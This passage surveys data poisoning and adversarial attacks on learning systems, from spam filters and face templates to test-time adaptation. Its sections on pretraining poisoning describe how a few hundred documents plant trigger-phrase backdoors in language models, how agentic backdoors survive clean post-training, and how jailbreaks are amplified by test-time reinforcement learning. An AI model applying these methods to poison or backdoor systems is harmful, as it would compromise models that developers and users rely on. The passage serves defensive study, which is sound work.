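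The clean images that the defence came closest to removing were near-duplicates of each other. This is a minor problem for photos, but mail contains many near-duplicates, such as newsletters and receipts, so the defence would probably raise more false alarms on mail. Carlini himself expects future attacks to defeat the defence.

### Backdoors with correct pseudo-labels

A backdoor affects every input that contains the attacker's trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target in advance. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a semi-supervised classifier by poisoning only the unlabelled data. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works and proposes a defence.

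The attacker adds a faint pattern, called a trigger, to unlabelled images that belong to the desired class. The model gives these images the right pseudo-label, learns that the trigger predicts the class, and later gives the same label to other images with the trigger. The pseudo-labels on the poisoned images can all be correct, so checking them would reveal no errors. The heavy distortions used in methods like FixMatch destroy simple triggers, such as a small white square, but attacks designed for this setting use patterns that survive. These attacks can control about 90% of the model's outputs on images with the trigger.

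Many defences for ordinary supervised learning need more labelled data than a semi-supervised user has. Wang and colleagues use three measures that don't:

- They blur the images slightly, which weakens triggers that resemble fine-grained noise.
- Early in training, they teach the model which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to, because a trigger is harder to link to the exclusion of every other class than to one class.
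- Later, they blend unlabelled images with labelled ones, giving the labelled image at least half the weight. The trigger then appears with many different labels.

They report that the defence cuts the average success rate of existing attacks from 84.7% to 1.8% without reducing accuracy on clean data. The first two measures stop most attacks but lower accuracy, and the blending is meant to restore it. A supporting theorem concerns how well the classifier learns, but sets no limit on an attacker's success. An attacker who knows about the blurring could look for a trigger that survives it, so these results don't show that the defence would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

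*DEFUSE* (2026), a related defence, detects backdoored images for self-supervised encoders, which learn to represent images without labels. When an attacker altered the images specifically to mislead the detector, its score for separating backdoored from clean images fell to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding random noise to the altered images raised the score to 0.90. This restores much of the protection, but the attacker could presumably adapt again.

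Backdoors are also possible without labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) considers models that only sort unlabelled images into groups. The attacker can add a few images but has no other access, and relies on poisoned images affecting different models similarly.

### Poisoned text for language models

Language models learn from unlabelled text on a far larger scale. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word (a token) in text collected mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use much smaller, curated datasets to turn the model into an assistant.

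Poisoned text must survive data selection before it can affect the model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments planted on web pages would survive. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the corpus they studied. They tested only one set of filters, so the figure may be quite different for another developer. They also posted nothing on real sites, where moderation could lower it.

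### Does a larger model need more poison?

Earlier work usually measured poison as a share of the corpus, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) left open how model size affects vulnerability. If the attacker needed a fixed share, large models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million tokens of poison for a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

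Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far less poisoned data is enough for a simple backdoor. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more clean text for larger models. The backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

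The shop example suggests a reason. In that example, the number of messages the attacker needs depends on how much genuine mail falls in the region, not on the size of the rest of the mailbox. A trigger phrase that never occurs in ordinary text is like a region with no genuine mail, so adding more ordinary text does little to dilute the poison. Larger models also learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out.

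But Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor during pretraining and did not test whether it survives realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment of their own, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models of three sizes on poisoned text, then used clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take a harmful action when it encountered a trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took that action at least once in 32 attempts at the same task. Graf and colleagues also looked at models after clean post-training, but their poison had no trigger and was meant to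 make the model generally favour one company over its competitor.

| | Model sizes | Effect after clean post-training, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, one trigger | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7% success |
| Hu and colleagues, another trigger | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 2.1%, 4.0%, 10.5% success |
| Graf and colleagues | Five, from 65 million to 1.3 billion | Preference shifted by 7.4, 5.6, 4.9, 0.9 and 2.6 points |

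In all three rows, 0.1% of the pretraining text was poison. Larger models retained more of the backdoor in one study and less of the planted preference in the other. Before post-training, the preference had shifted by about 19 to 21 points at every size, so the poison had affected the larger models as much as the smaller ones, and more of its effect was then lost in the larger models. The two results may differ because post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about the two companies, but never includes the trigger, so it does little to remove the response to it. The studies also differ in model size, training data and measure of success, any of which could explain the difference instead.

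Hu and colleagues' results don't establish how the required number of poisoned documents changes with model size. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. The larger models may have kept the backdoor partly because they were trained on less clean data per parameter.

Enough documents to plant a backdoor may also be far too few to make it reliable after post-training. Hu and colleagues' largest model took the harmful action on 1.4% of tasks, even with 32 attempts at each, when the poison was 2,500 documents. Those contained roughly as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. The same set-up with 200 times as much poison reached 20%. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison gave 0.8%, so the exact values mean little.

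Together, the experiments show that the number of documents needed to plant a simple backdoor hardly grows with model size, at least up to 13 billion parameters. They don't show how many documents are needed for a more complex behaviour to survive post-training, or whether the pattern continues in much larger models.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

A developer can't rely on a general loss of quality to reveal a small amount of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training text is corrupted. In a simple theory, the damage is proportional to ε², so reducing the poison tenfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold. This is because a little poison moves the model's parameters only slightly from their best setting for clean text, and small changes around that setting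 barely affect performance.

The damage in their experiments followed a non-integer power of ε, which they attribute to the importance of rare examples in the data. Both the exponent and the scale of the damage increased with model size. These results concern the model's general quality, which a working backdoor can leave almost unchanged. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard tests after pretraining.

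Filtering the text is difficult for a similar reason, since the filter would have to catch nearly all of a very small number of documents. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that survives such defences. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the training text removed the less natural kinds of poison, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. They suggest that developers treat comments separately from a page's main text and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Hu and colleagues recommend also checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, which doesn't require finding the poison or knowing the trigger.

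## Classifiers that keep learning from a stream an adversary can feed

An attacker who poisons a fixed pool gets one chance, because the learner trains once. Many filters instead retrain on new messages, either weekly or after each one. An attacker can then send a few messages, see how the filter's behaviour changes, and adjust the next ones. The attacker can also spread the attack over months, so that no step is larger than the ordinary changes the filter is meant to follow.

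### Spam that responds to the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Learning methods designed for drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier, as happens when spammers reword their messages to get past a filter.

The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments is naive Bayes. It gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and flags a message if the total is above a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores can add the lowest-scoring words until the total falls just below the threshold. The researchers assumed that the spammer loses 1 unit of utility for each added word and gains 20 for each delivered message, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile.

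Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer had added words. They then built a filter that accounts for such changes. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

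The new filter relies on the spammer adding as few words as possible to disguise a message. Such a message only just passes as legitimate, and removing any one of the added words would make it recognisable as spam again. A spammer who added several more words than necessary would probably get through, because the message would no longer be a minimal disguise of any spam message.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the filter retraining on labels it had assigned itself. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The innocent words the spammer used became common in spam and stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them, then went back to them once they looked innocent again.

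These results assume that the spammer knows the filter completely and that the original training data are clean. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the first assumption unrealistic, but that may not matter much, because they also give efficient algorithms that let an attacker learn enough to defeat a linear classifier, such as a filter that adds up word scores.

### Poison with the correct label

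In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues dropped the assumption that training data is clean. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, in a setting where an organisation regularly retrains it on everyone's mail. Their attacker can write the body of a message but not its header, and the filter always trains on the attack messages as spam. Those labels are correct, so checking them by hand would not stop the attack.

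The attacker wants legitimate mail to end up in the spam folder so that users give up on the filter. Each attack message therefore contains a whole dictionary. SpamBayes scores a word by dividing its frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail, with a correction for rare words. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.1%/(0.1% + 1%), or about 0.09. After 100 attack messages, it occurs in 105 of 5,100 spam messages and its score is 0.67. The scores of the other words in the dictionary rise too.

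An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages and filled them with 90,000 common words from online discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack is easier to notice than its 1% share of messages would imply, because the messages are very long. When the attacker controlled 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the others combined.

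A smaller attack can block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to a mailbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 targets.

### Dragging a running mean

Neither study calculates how far an attacker can push a classifier that updates after every example. Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculate this limit in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* for a very simple detector, of the kind used to spot unusual requests to a web server. The detector represents each request as a point, accepts any point within distance 1 of the mean of past points, and then updates the mean to include it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful request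 that lies outside that distance.

The attacker's best move is to send a point at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the harmful request. The mean shifts slightly towards it, the accepted region shifts too, and the next point can be a little further out. If the detector starts with n points and never forgets any, the i-th attack point is one of n + i, so it moves the mean by 1/(n + i). These steps add up to about ln(1 + i/n), and moving the mean by a distance D therefore takes about

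n(e^D − 1)

points. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is about 19,000.

A detector that must follow changes in traffic can't give old data that much weight. If it keeps a fixed window of n points, and each new point replaces a random old one or an average one, each attack point moves the mean by 1/n on average, so the attacker needs only nD points, or 3,000. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored point nearest to the new one, which should keep the window more diverse, but the attacker's progress was still linear.

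A long memory gives almost no advantage when the harmful request is close to the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov examined 20 kinds of real exploit, and the furthest was only about 0.18 beyond the boundary. These are the approximate numbers of points an attacker needs if it sends all the traffic.

| Detector | To move the mean by 0.18 | To move the mean by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 initial points, unlimited memory | 197 | 19,086 |
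| Window of 1,000 points | 180 | 3,000 |
| Window of 100 points | 18 | 300 |

A shorter window helps the detector follow real drift, but it helps an attacker just as much. Suppose genuine requests are all alike at any one time but move steadily in some direction. The mean lags behind them, and if the lag exceeds 1, the detector rejects the requests and stops learning from them. At a lag of exactly 1, each request moves the mean by 1/n, which is both the fastest drift the detector can follow and the fastest an attacker can push the mean. With unlimited memory, both speeds keep falling, and after 20,000 requests the detector can follow a drift of only 1/20,000 per request.

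### When genuine traffic pulls back

The attacker's position is much worse if genuine requests keep arriving as well. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic and the genuine requests stay centred on their original mean. Each attack point pushes the mean outwards by 1/n, while each genuine point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the mean never moves further than

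D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the classifier by at most about 0.05, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 3 would take 75% of the traffic. This limit doesn't depend on the window size, though a shorter window lets the attacker reach it sooner.

For the 20 exploits, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation with one exploit whose predicted threshold was 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Supplying that much traffic would be hard on a busy site, but probably not on a quiet one.

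The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting genuine requests. If the mean has moved by more than 2, the detector rejects them all, because they all lie within 1 of the old mean. The attacker then controls every update, and nothing pulls the mean back. The limit also assumes that genuine traffic doesn't drift. If it drifts towards the exploit, the attacker has less distance to cover.

### A second face in the template

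Some phones update their record of the owner's face or fingerprint, called a template, each time they recognise the owner. This lets them cope with a new beard or ageing skin. No one confirms that the new sample came from the owner, so the phone uses the successful match as a pseudo-label.

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) simulates an attack on such updates in face recognition. The attacker has one photo of the owner and physical access to the phone, and wears coloured glasses whose pattern makes the attacker's face register as partway between the two people's. With the first pair, the result must be close enough to the owner's face for the phone to accept it. With each later pair, it can be closer to the attacker's own face, until the phone accepts the attacker without glasses. The same gradual movement occurs in the running-mean attack and in harmless drift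 that a classifier follows correctly.

They tried 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, and each template started with ten genuine images. An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary photos. The success rates for FaceNet, a recognition network, were as follows.

| How the system compares faces | After 1 accepted sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
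| Distance to the template's mean | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Same, with more weight on recent samples | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Distance to the nearest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Same, with more weight on recent samples | 86% | 97% | 97% |

Weighting recent samples helps a system follow a face as it ages, but it also made the attack much faster. Comparing a face with the nearest stored sample is riskier still, because each accepted sample extends the accepted region by a full radius in that sample's direction. In the earlier example, an attacker could move such a detector a distance of 3 with three points instead of thousands.

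These figures assume that the attacker knows the recognition network and how the system updates. When the attacker designed the glasses on a different network, the success rate fell to around 15%, mostly because the system never accepted a first sample. The glasses were only drawn onto photos. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that the attack needs finer control than ordinary impersonation, so it may be harder with real glasses.

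The owner would probably not notice the attack, because the system kept all the old samples and still recognised the owner almost as well as before. Lovisotto and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack by Biggio and colleagues on a system that discarded old samples. That system rejected the real user more than 40% of the time after five attack samples, and more than 90% after ten. Keeping old samples therefore slows the attack but also makes it harder to notice.

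Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking the direction of updates. Attack samples all pull the template towards one other person, while the owner's samples usually shift it in less consistent directions. This check caught more than 99% of attacks by the second accepted sample, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photos. At that setting it also flagged about 7% of genuine updates, or around 14% when the owner wore glasses or sunglasses. A phone that makes 1,000 genuine updates a year would raise about 70 false alarms, and if attacks are rare, almost every alarm will be false. The check also compares consecutive samples, but on a phone in daily use the owner's samples would often come between the attacker's.

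### Models that adapt to each batch of inputs

Test-time adaptation updates a neural network on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, usually by training it to make more confident predictions or to match its own pseudo-labels. Developers use it to cope with distribution shift, but it makes the prediction for one person's input depend on other people's inputs.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that a few manipulated inputs can change a model's predictions on other, ordinary ones. This can happen through batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts the average of a feature over a batch of inputs and divides by its spread. Suppose the model's decision depends on whether the normalised value is positive, and 99 inputs in a batch of 100 have feature values that average 0. If the attacker's single input has a value of 30, the batch average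 rises to 0.3. An ordinary input with a value of 0.2, which would have been positive after normalisation, is now negative, although the attacker hasn't changed that input or any of the model's trained weights.

The same paper explores two defences, estimating these statistics more robustly and starting from a model already trained to resist manipulated inputs. In the example, the median would move by only about 0.01. But for bell-shaped data, the median needs about 57% more inputs than the average to be equally precise, which matters when batches are small.

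The danger of such attacks depends on what the attacker can see. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) criticises earlier studies for often giving the attacker the model's current weights, which is unrealistic when the weights change constantly. It also argues that every input the attacker sends should count towards the attack's budget, even those that only probe the model. Under more realistic limits, adaptation methods were more robust than earlier work had suggested. This fits the face-recognition results, where attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker didn't know the network.

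An operator can easily notice an attack that lowers accuracy overall or on one whole class. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the model misclassify only inputs carrying a trigger and leaves its other predictions looking normal. The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker needs no access to the original training data. Success and concealment can conflict, and the attack prioritises success.

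### Hostile prompts and majority votes

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own majority answers. If the developer collects the questions from users, an attacker can submit ones on which the majority answer is wrong, and Wang and colleagues showed that sampling more responses doesn't help on those questions. An attacker can also use questions on which the model is almost evenly divided. If a model gives the right one of two answers 55% of the time, a majority vote over 65 responses is still wrong about one time in five, so an attacker who submits 100 such questions can expect about 20 wrong labels from the first round of votes.

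*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests what happens when the attacker's questions are jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The experimenters mixed jailbreaks into a set of competition mathematics problems and trained small language models on their own majority answers. Training strengthened whatever a model already tended to do with the jailbreaks, so models that mostly refused became safer and models that mostly complied became more harmful. Both kinds got worse at reasoning, so even an attack that fails to produce harmful behaviour degrades the model.

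This suggests that the attacker's choice of prompts matters more than their number. An attacker who can test prompts beforehand on the model or a similar one would submit only jailbreaks that succeed on most tries.

Prompts that made the model answer a jailbreak and a reasoning problem together had a stronger harmful effect. This is likely because the reward depends on the final answer to the reasoning problem but also reinforces the harmful text in the same response. If so, checking the mathematics with a program, one of the better remedies for wrong majorities, would reinforce the harmful text too.

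### Checking updates before they take effect

One defence is to test each new example before learning from it. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compared its errors on 50 others. They repeated this with five random samples. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught every dictionary message in the test and flagged no ordinary spam.

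The method needs several extra rounds of training for every message, and labelled mail that the attacker hasn't poisoned. It also failed against the attack aimed at a single future message, because the harm didn't show up on the mail available for testing. It would probably miss the running-mean attack too, because each point moves the mean of a 1,000-point window by only a thousandth of the radius.

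Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each training round, since the dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but with just 1% attack messages the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

An attacker's small steps are easier to detect together than one at a time, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, and checking what share of genuine requests the updated detector would reject. If the share is above a set limit, the system returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning for a while. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.058 on average, even allowing for the genuine requests that the detector rejects.

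The delay keeps the detector up to a day behind real changes. The check also needs a set of requests known to be genuine, and that set goes out of date. If traffic really has changed, a detector that follows it will start to reject the old requests, which will set off the check and stop the learning just when the detector needs to adapt. An attacker could also set off the check to keep the detector from adapting. Someone therefore has to keep adding recent, verified requests to the trusted set, which brings back some of the labelling that learning from the stream was supposed to avoid.

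On phones and laptops, the owner can easily confirm an update. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before it updates a face template. This would stop the attack with the glasses unless the attacker also knew the PIN or password, but the owner has to type it for every update. Phone makers added face recognition largely to spare people from typing one, which may be why Apple's Face ID also updates after an ordinary successful match.

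## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the test inputs

If a spam filter never learns from incoming mail, spammers can't use that mail to change how it classifies, but they still choose which messages it sees. If the filter must label every message, no guarantee about its error rate is possible, because a spammer can keep resending a single message that gets through.

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and every message at or above some unknown threshold is spam. In the training data, all messages with scores up to 0.4 are legitimate and all those with scores of 0.5 or higher are spam. If the test messages come from the same source, few of them will fall between 0.4 and 0.5, so the exact threshold hardly matters. But a spammer can make every message score 0.45. The training data are consistent with a threshold on either side of that score, so whichever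 label the filter chooses may be wrong every time. More training data narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

### Errors and false rejections

The filter can avoid these errors by abstaining. It could avoid all errors by abstaining on everything, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often it rejects honest mail. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, bound both quantities. Let P be the distribution of the training inputs, Q the distribution of the test inputs, f the true rule, h the classifier and S the set of inputs it accepts. The two quantities are

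error = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x is in S], with x drawn from Q, and

false rejections = Pr[x is not in S], with x drawn from P.

The second uses P because no method can promise to accept most of Q. If all the test messages are unlike anything in the training data, the filter should reject them all. A limit on false rejections under P still protects ordinary mail when the mix of messages changes. If the filter rejects 1% of P, then kinds of messages that are at most five times as common in Q as in P can add at most five percentage points to the rejection rate under Q.

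The error is measured as a share of all test inputs, not just the accepted ones. If a filter rejects 90% of the traffic and its errors make up 5% of all traffic, half of the labels it gives are wrong.

### Rejecting where classifiers disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues let the filter examine the whole batch of test messages, without labels, before it decides which to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

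1. Train a classifier h that fits the labelled data.
2. Among all rules that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

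In the threshold example, suppose h puts the threshold at 0.45 and ε is 5%. A batch of 1,000 test messages contains 780 outside the gap, 180 between 0.45 and 0.5, and 40 between 0.4 and 0.45. A rule with its threshold at 0.5 fits the training data equally well but disagrees with h on 180 messages, so the filter rejects everything between 0.45 and 0.5. In the next round, the rule that disagrees most with h has its threshold just above 0.4. It disagrees on only 40 messages, or 4%, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops. The filter labels 820 messages and makes at most 40 mistakes, wherever the true threshold is.

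The error bound holds because the true rule f also fits the training data, so f is always a candidate for c. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on those messages and the algorithm would not stop. False rejections are rare because the filter never rejects a training input, and honest messages resemble the training inputs. With 100 training messages, a new honest message falls in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every training message on its side. By symmetry, the chance of this is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

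Co-training uses disagreement on unlabelled data to eliminate rules, while Rejectron keeps the rules and rejects the inputs they disagree on. Rejectron also never trains on labels it assigned itself, so the spammer's messages can't change h. At worst, they make the filter reject regions that contain no training messages.

The spammer may know the training data, the true rule and h before writing the batch, because the filter chooses its rejections last. To state the general bound we need the VC dimension d of a class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, since no threshold can make the lower of two scores spam and the higher one legitimate. With n training and n test inputs, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the error and the false rejections are both at most

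√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

whatever the test inputs are. For d = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 15% with n = 1,000 and 5% with n = 10,000. The formula is pessimistic for thresholds, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of the two rates can't fall faster than √(d/n). Without distribution shift, the error falls roughly as d/n. A shift therefore means that halving the bound takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much.

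The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and stays the same. If the best rule in the class errs on a small share η of both distributions, errors and rejections of order √η are unavoidable in the worst case, so 1% noise can lead to errors and rejections of around 10%. The guarantee still holds if the attacker adds any number of correctly labelled examples to the training data, because these never rule out the true rule.

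The filter also has to wait for the whole batch, although Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that running it daily can still be useful for flagging images after publication. They extend the guarantee to future inputs from the same distribution Q, but only if the adversary chooses Q without knowing the classifier h. A spammer who sees which messages got through can write a different batch, and the filter must then compute its rejections again.

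They tested the approach on handwritten letters, using a version that decides what to reject without using the training labels. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted. Most of the inputs it rejected were either letters that an adversary had repeated because the classifier got them wrong, or capital letters when the training set had only lower-case ones. They present this as a proof of concept, and warn against using the method when the training data underrepresent some group of people, since it may reject mainly inputs from that group.

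### Why finding the disagreements is hard

Step 2 is the computational obstacle. To find c, Rejectron builds an artificial dataset containing n + 1 copies of each training input, labeled by h, and each accepted test input with the opposite of h's label. It then looks for the rule with the fewest errors on this dataset. Usually no rule fits it perfectly, even if the original data contain no noise, and finding the rule with the fewest errors is then NP-hard for some very simple classes.

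A different algorithm wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Kalai and Kanade about conjunctions, which are rules such as "spam if it has a link and an attachment". Without assumptions about P, learning conjunctions with this kind of guarantee is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas, which label an input positive if any one of several conjunctions holds. Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

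### Accepting or refusing the whole batch

One response is to settle for a weaker guarantee, under which the learner may reject the whole test set. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduced a framework of the same name that does this. With high probability, if the learner accepts the test set, its classifier must have an error of at most ε on the test distribution (soundness), and if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept (completeness).

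The learner needs to check only for differences between the two distributions that could mislead its classifier. Testing whether the distributions are equal can take an exponential number of samples when there are many features. In the method of Klivans and colleagues, the learner compares moments, which are averages of products of a few features, and refuses if any of them differ noticeably. This works for rules that fit closely between two polynomials of low degree, one never above the rule and the other never below it. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. So if the moments match, a polynomial that closely fits the rule in training also fits it in the test data.

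Another method checks how many test inputs fall where plausible rules disagree, and refuses the whole batch if too many do. In the threshold example, about 2% of honest messages would fall in the gap, but 22% of the batch does. The learner would therefore refuse all 1,000 messages, including the 780 whose labels are certain. This is a serious weakness, because a spammer can use it to stop the filter from classifying anybody's mail.

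The learner assumes that the training inputs have a convenient known distribution, such as a Gaussian, but assumes nothing about the test inputs. Under such assumptions, Klivans and colleagues obtained efficient algorithms for several classes of classifiers. For halfspaces (linear threshold rules) whose boundary passes through the origin, the running time is polynomial in the number of features p and in 1/ε. For general halfspaces without label noise, it is p^O(log 1/ε). For convex sets, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √p, but any learner of this kind needs time exponential in p, so certifying a classifier can take far longer than training it.

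Without assumptions about the distributions, refusing whole batches is no easier than rejecting single inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved this by converting a learner that refuses whole batches into one that rejects single inputs. If the batch learner accepts, its classifier can label every input. If it refuses, it has in effect detected a difference between the training and test inputs, which their method amplifies to divide the inputs into regions. The method then rejects the regions that consist almost entirely of test inputs. Refusing whole batches is therefore also hard for halfspaces when the training distribution is arbitrary. The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set.

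If the training distribution is convenient, rejecting single inputs can be efficient too. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms for halfspaces and other basic classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this to more classes. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average over the inputs the classifier labels positive is much larger in the test data than in the training data. It rejects the inputs where that polynomial is largest, does the same for negative labels, and repeats. Each step removes a larger share of test inputs than of training inputs, which limits false rejections.

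For DNF formulas made of s conjunctions over uniformly random binary features, this reduces the running time from about p^√s to p^O(log² s). The improvement is large for very large formulas. But √s and (log₂ s)² are equal at s = 65,536, and the hidden constants are unknown, so the result doesn't show that the method is faster for formulas of ordinary size.

Noisy labels weaken all these guarantees. The usual error bound includes both the lowest achievable training error and λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. Nobody can measure λ without test labels, so the learner may accept a batch in which the true rule has changed. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows how to remove the training error term. If the best rule errs on 2% of each distribution, λ is 4%, so the old guarantee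 allows an error of 6% and the new one 4%, plus ε in each case. Stavropoulos also proves that a broad family of algorithms needs time p^Ω(1/ε) to achieve the new guarantee for halfspaces, even with Gaussian training inputs.

### Abstaining in a stream

Some filters must respond to each message as it arrives instead of waiting for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study this setting in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In a stream of T inputs, some are honest draws from a fixed distribution, and an adversary injects the rest. The learner labels each input or abstains, and is then told the correct label but never whether the input was honest. Its total error counts every wrong label but counts abstentions only on honest inputs, so a low total error remains possible however many inputs the adversary injects.

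For thresholds, an adversary can make a learner that must label every input err almost every time by sending inputs from the remaining gap. A learner that abstains in the gap makes no mistakes. The n-th honest input falls in the gap with probability at most 2/n, by the same symmetry argument as before, and injected inputs can only shrink the gap. The expected number of abstentions on honest inputs is therefore at most about 2 ln T, or 14 in 1,000 messages.

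Abstaining whenever two plausible rules disagree is too cautious for richer classes of rules. If spam scores may form two separate intervals, the second could be almost anywhere, so the learner would keep abstaining on nearly every score. The learner does better by guessing that a score between two known legitimate scores is legitimate. Each mistake then reveals a new spam interval, and there are only a few.

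Goel and colleagues turn this idea into a general algorithm for a learner that knows the honest distribution. The algorithm measures its remaining uncertainty by the probability that the rules consistent with the labels so far can label k fresh honest inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it calculates what this probability would become under each label. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher value, so a mistake cuts the uncertainty by at least 40%. The algorithm makes at most d² log T mistakes in expectation and abstains on at most 6d honest inputs.

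Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) improved this in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* by combining the probabilities for all k into one weighted sum. With d = 10 and a million messages, their bound is 480 mistakes and two expected abstentions on honest messages, down from about 1,400 and 60. But both algorithms need a lot of information about honest mail. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the required probabilities directly would take T^O(d) samples.

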